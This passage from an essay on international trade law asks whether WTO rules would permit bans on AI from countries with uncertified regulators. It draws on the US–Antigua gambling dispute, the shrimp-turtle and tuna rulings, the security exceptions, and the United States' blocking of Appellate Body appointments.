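On the fourth step, the first panel had said the United States should have negotiated with Antigua. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, disagreed, because nobody could compare the ban with talks whose outcome was unknown. It also ruled that the complaining country must propose an alternative, and the defending country must then show why it would not work. The defender does not have to identify and rule out every possible alternative itself. Antigua had proposed nothing else that the judges considered a real alternative, so the ban passed the necessity test.

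The United States still lost, because the exception also forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail". Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races by phone or online. The United States said that its criminal laws still prohibited this. The judges did not decide what American law allowed, but found that the United States had not proved that the ban applied equally to its own companies.

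Antigua had also argued that American prosecutors treated foreign companies more harshly than domestic ones. The Appellate Body rejected this because the panel had relied on only five examples. A country accused of enforcing an AI ban selectively might have a similar defence, at least until it had a longer record of enforcement.

### Twenty-one million dollars a year

In March 2007 a WTO panel found that the United States had not complied. Congress had passed the payment law by then but left the horse-racing question open. Antigua asked for the right to impose $3.44 billion a year in trade retaliation (Tombat, *Antigua can 'legally' pirate American films and music, says WTO*, 2007). The United States put the damage at about $500,000 (Poker Players Alliance, *WTO Clears $21M in Sanctions Vs. US*, 2007).

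The arbitrators allowed $21 million, about 0.6% of what Antigua had asked for. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that two of the three assumed the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to foreigners. The third disagreed and would have counted the loss of the wider market.

Retaliation usually means tariffs, but Antigua is too small for its tariffs to hurt the United States. The arbitrators instead let it suspend American copyrights, patents and other intellectual property rights up to the permitted value. Antigua later threatened to do this, but in January 2025 the two countries still had no settlement. Antigua's government said reaching one might take "another generation", according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

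The United States also began withdrawing the promise it had broken. USTR, the US trade negotiator's office, said in 2007 that the dispute would become moot once the withdrawal was complete. WTO rules allow a country to withdraw a promise if it offers to compensate the trading partners affected. A government planning to exclude foreign AI could use the same procedure to withdraw its promises on services, though the compensation might be large.

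### Would a certification ban be lawful?

Trager and colleagues argue in their appendix that trade law would probably allow the bans. They accept that whether it covers AI at all is debatable, but assume that it does. The main WTO agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues consider the risks from AI serious enough to justify considerable restrictions, and think the bans would probably pass the necessity test if they reduced those risks.

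They also rely on international standards. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade generally favours rules based on such standards, because an importing country could otherwise write rules to suit its own companies. The IAIO could supply the standards for AI.

This helps only if the standards count as international. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body ruled that a standard was not international because new members could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. The IAIO's standards would have the same problem if a few major states founded it and admitted others only by invitation. The agreement also covers only goods, so it would help with a robot but not with a chatbot that runs abroad. It deals with products and how companies make them, whereas certification standards would judge the work of foreign regulators.

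The strongest objection comes from the fourth step of the necessity test. An excluded country could propose that the importing state test each model and admit those that pass, much as the EU checks products under its AI Act whatever their origin. The importing state would have to explain why testing was not enough. It could argue that tests may miss hidden dangers, and that only a regulator near the developer can supervise training and security. This argument is plausible for a frontier model, but much weaker for an office chair whose designer used an uncertified AI tool.

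The closest precedent is a dispute over shrimp. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could qualify for an exception, even though turtle-safe nets make no difference to the shrimp as food. This supports Trager and colleagues' view that the exceptions can arguably cover rules about how companies make a product.

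But the Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. American officials had demanded that exporting countries adopt essentially the same programme the United States used at home. They had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country. They had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt, but the complaining countries only four months. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked about as well, and to admit turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

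The second change poses a legal risk for jurisdictional certification, which would exclude even a careful developer if it were based in an uncertified country. Members could reduce this risk by letting such developers qualify through outside inspections. But the more developers qualified this way, the less pressure their government would face to improve its regulator.

The case would also make it risky to favour allies. If members excluded China for having an inadequate regulator but admitted models from the United States when it had no regulator, China would have a good discrimination claim. Members would also need to hold their own developers to the standards, because exempting a favoured domestic company could cause the same trouble that horse racing caused the United States.

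Judges may also consider why a government passed a law. In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured clean-energy projects using domestic materials. The United States said the credits protected public morals, including norms against unfair competition and coercion, but the panel rejected this defence. ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* notes that the legislative record described the law's purpose as industrial competitiveness. If politicians promised that certification would help domestic AI companies, a country challenging the requirement could use those promises as similar evidence.

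### The security exception

Trager and colleagues also point to a separate exception that lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States says each country has the right to decide this for itself, and it repeated that position in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) for the tax-credit case.

WTO panels have not accepted that view. The part of the exception most likely to cover an AI ban applies only during a war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel ruled that judges could decide for themselves whether such an emergency existed. It found that one existed between Russia and Ukraine, so it allowed Russia to restrict Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory.

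In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. They found that the tensions were not serious enough to count as an emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

A friendly country's weak AI regulator would be even less likely to qualify. A ban on Chinese AI might have a better chance if relations had deteriorated badly, but the importing state would be relying on the conflict rather than on the quality of China's regulator. The exception also covers action to carry out UN Security Council obligations. That could protect certification bans if the Council required them, but China and the United States can each veto its decisions.

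### What a ruling is worth

A country that loses before a panel can appeal, but since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new appeals, because the United States has blocked appointments. An appeal therefore keeps the ruling from taking effect, and the complaining country can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

The United States did this with the tax-credit ruling in February 2026, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a university newsletter that carries WTO news. At the same meeting, 130 members asked for the 95th time to begin filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States blocked the hundredth attempt that September, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. In Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*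 (2026), Norway's ambassador described the WTO's separate negotiations as "stuck" and said he was not really optimistic.

WTO rulings can still become final between countries that have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals. The EU and China have agreed to this, but the United States has not. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled against China in a patent dispute with the EU, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against the EU if it excluded Chinese AI, whereas the United States could appeal a ruling against a similar ban and keep the ban in place.

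China has rarely filed formal WTO complaints against AI restrictions. It filed one against American chip controls in December 2022, but does not appear to have filed another about AI or chip restrictions in 2025 or 2026. Its December 2025 complaint against India was somewhat related, since it concerned tariffs and other measures on information technology goods and solar equipment. China also objected to the EU's Cybersecurity Act proposal at a WTO meeting in June 2026, but that did not start a formal dispute.

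When the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and, as it had after the DeepSeek order, accused the United States of overstretching national security. It promised "necessary measures", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). China can restrict its own exports without waiting for a WTO ruling, and European governments had reason to take that threat seriously. A small country such as Antigua cannot make a comparable threat, so the loss of a working appeals system matters more to it.
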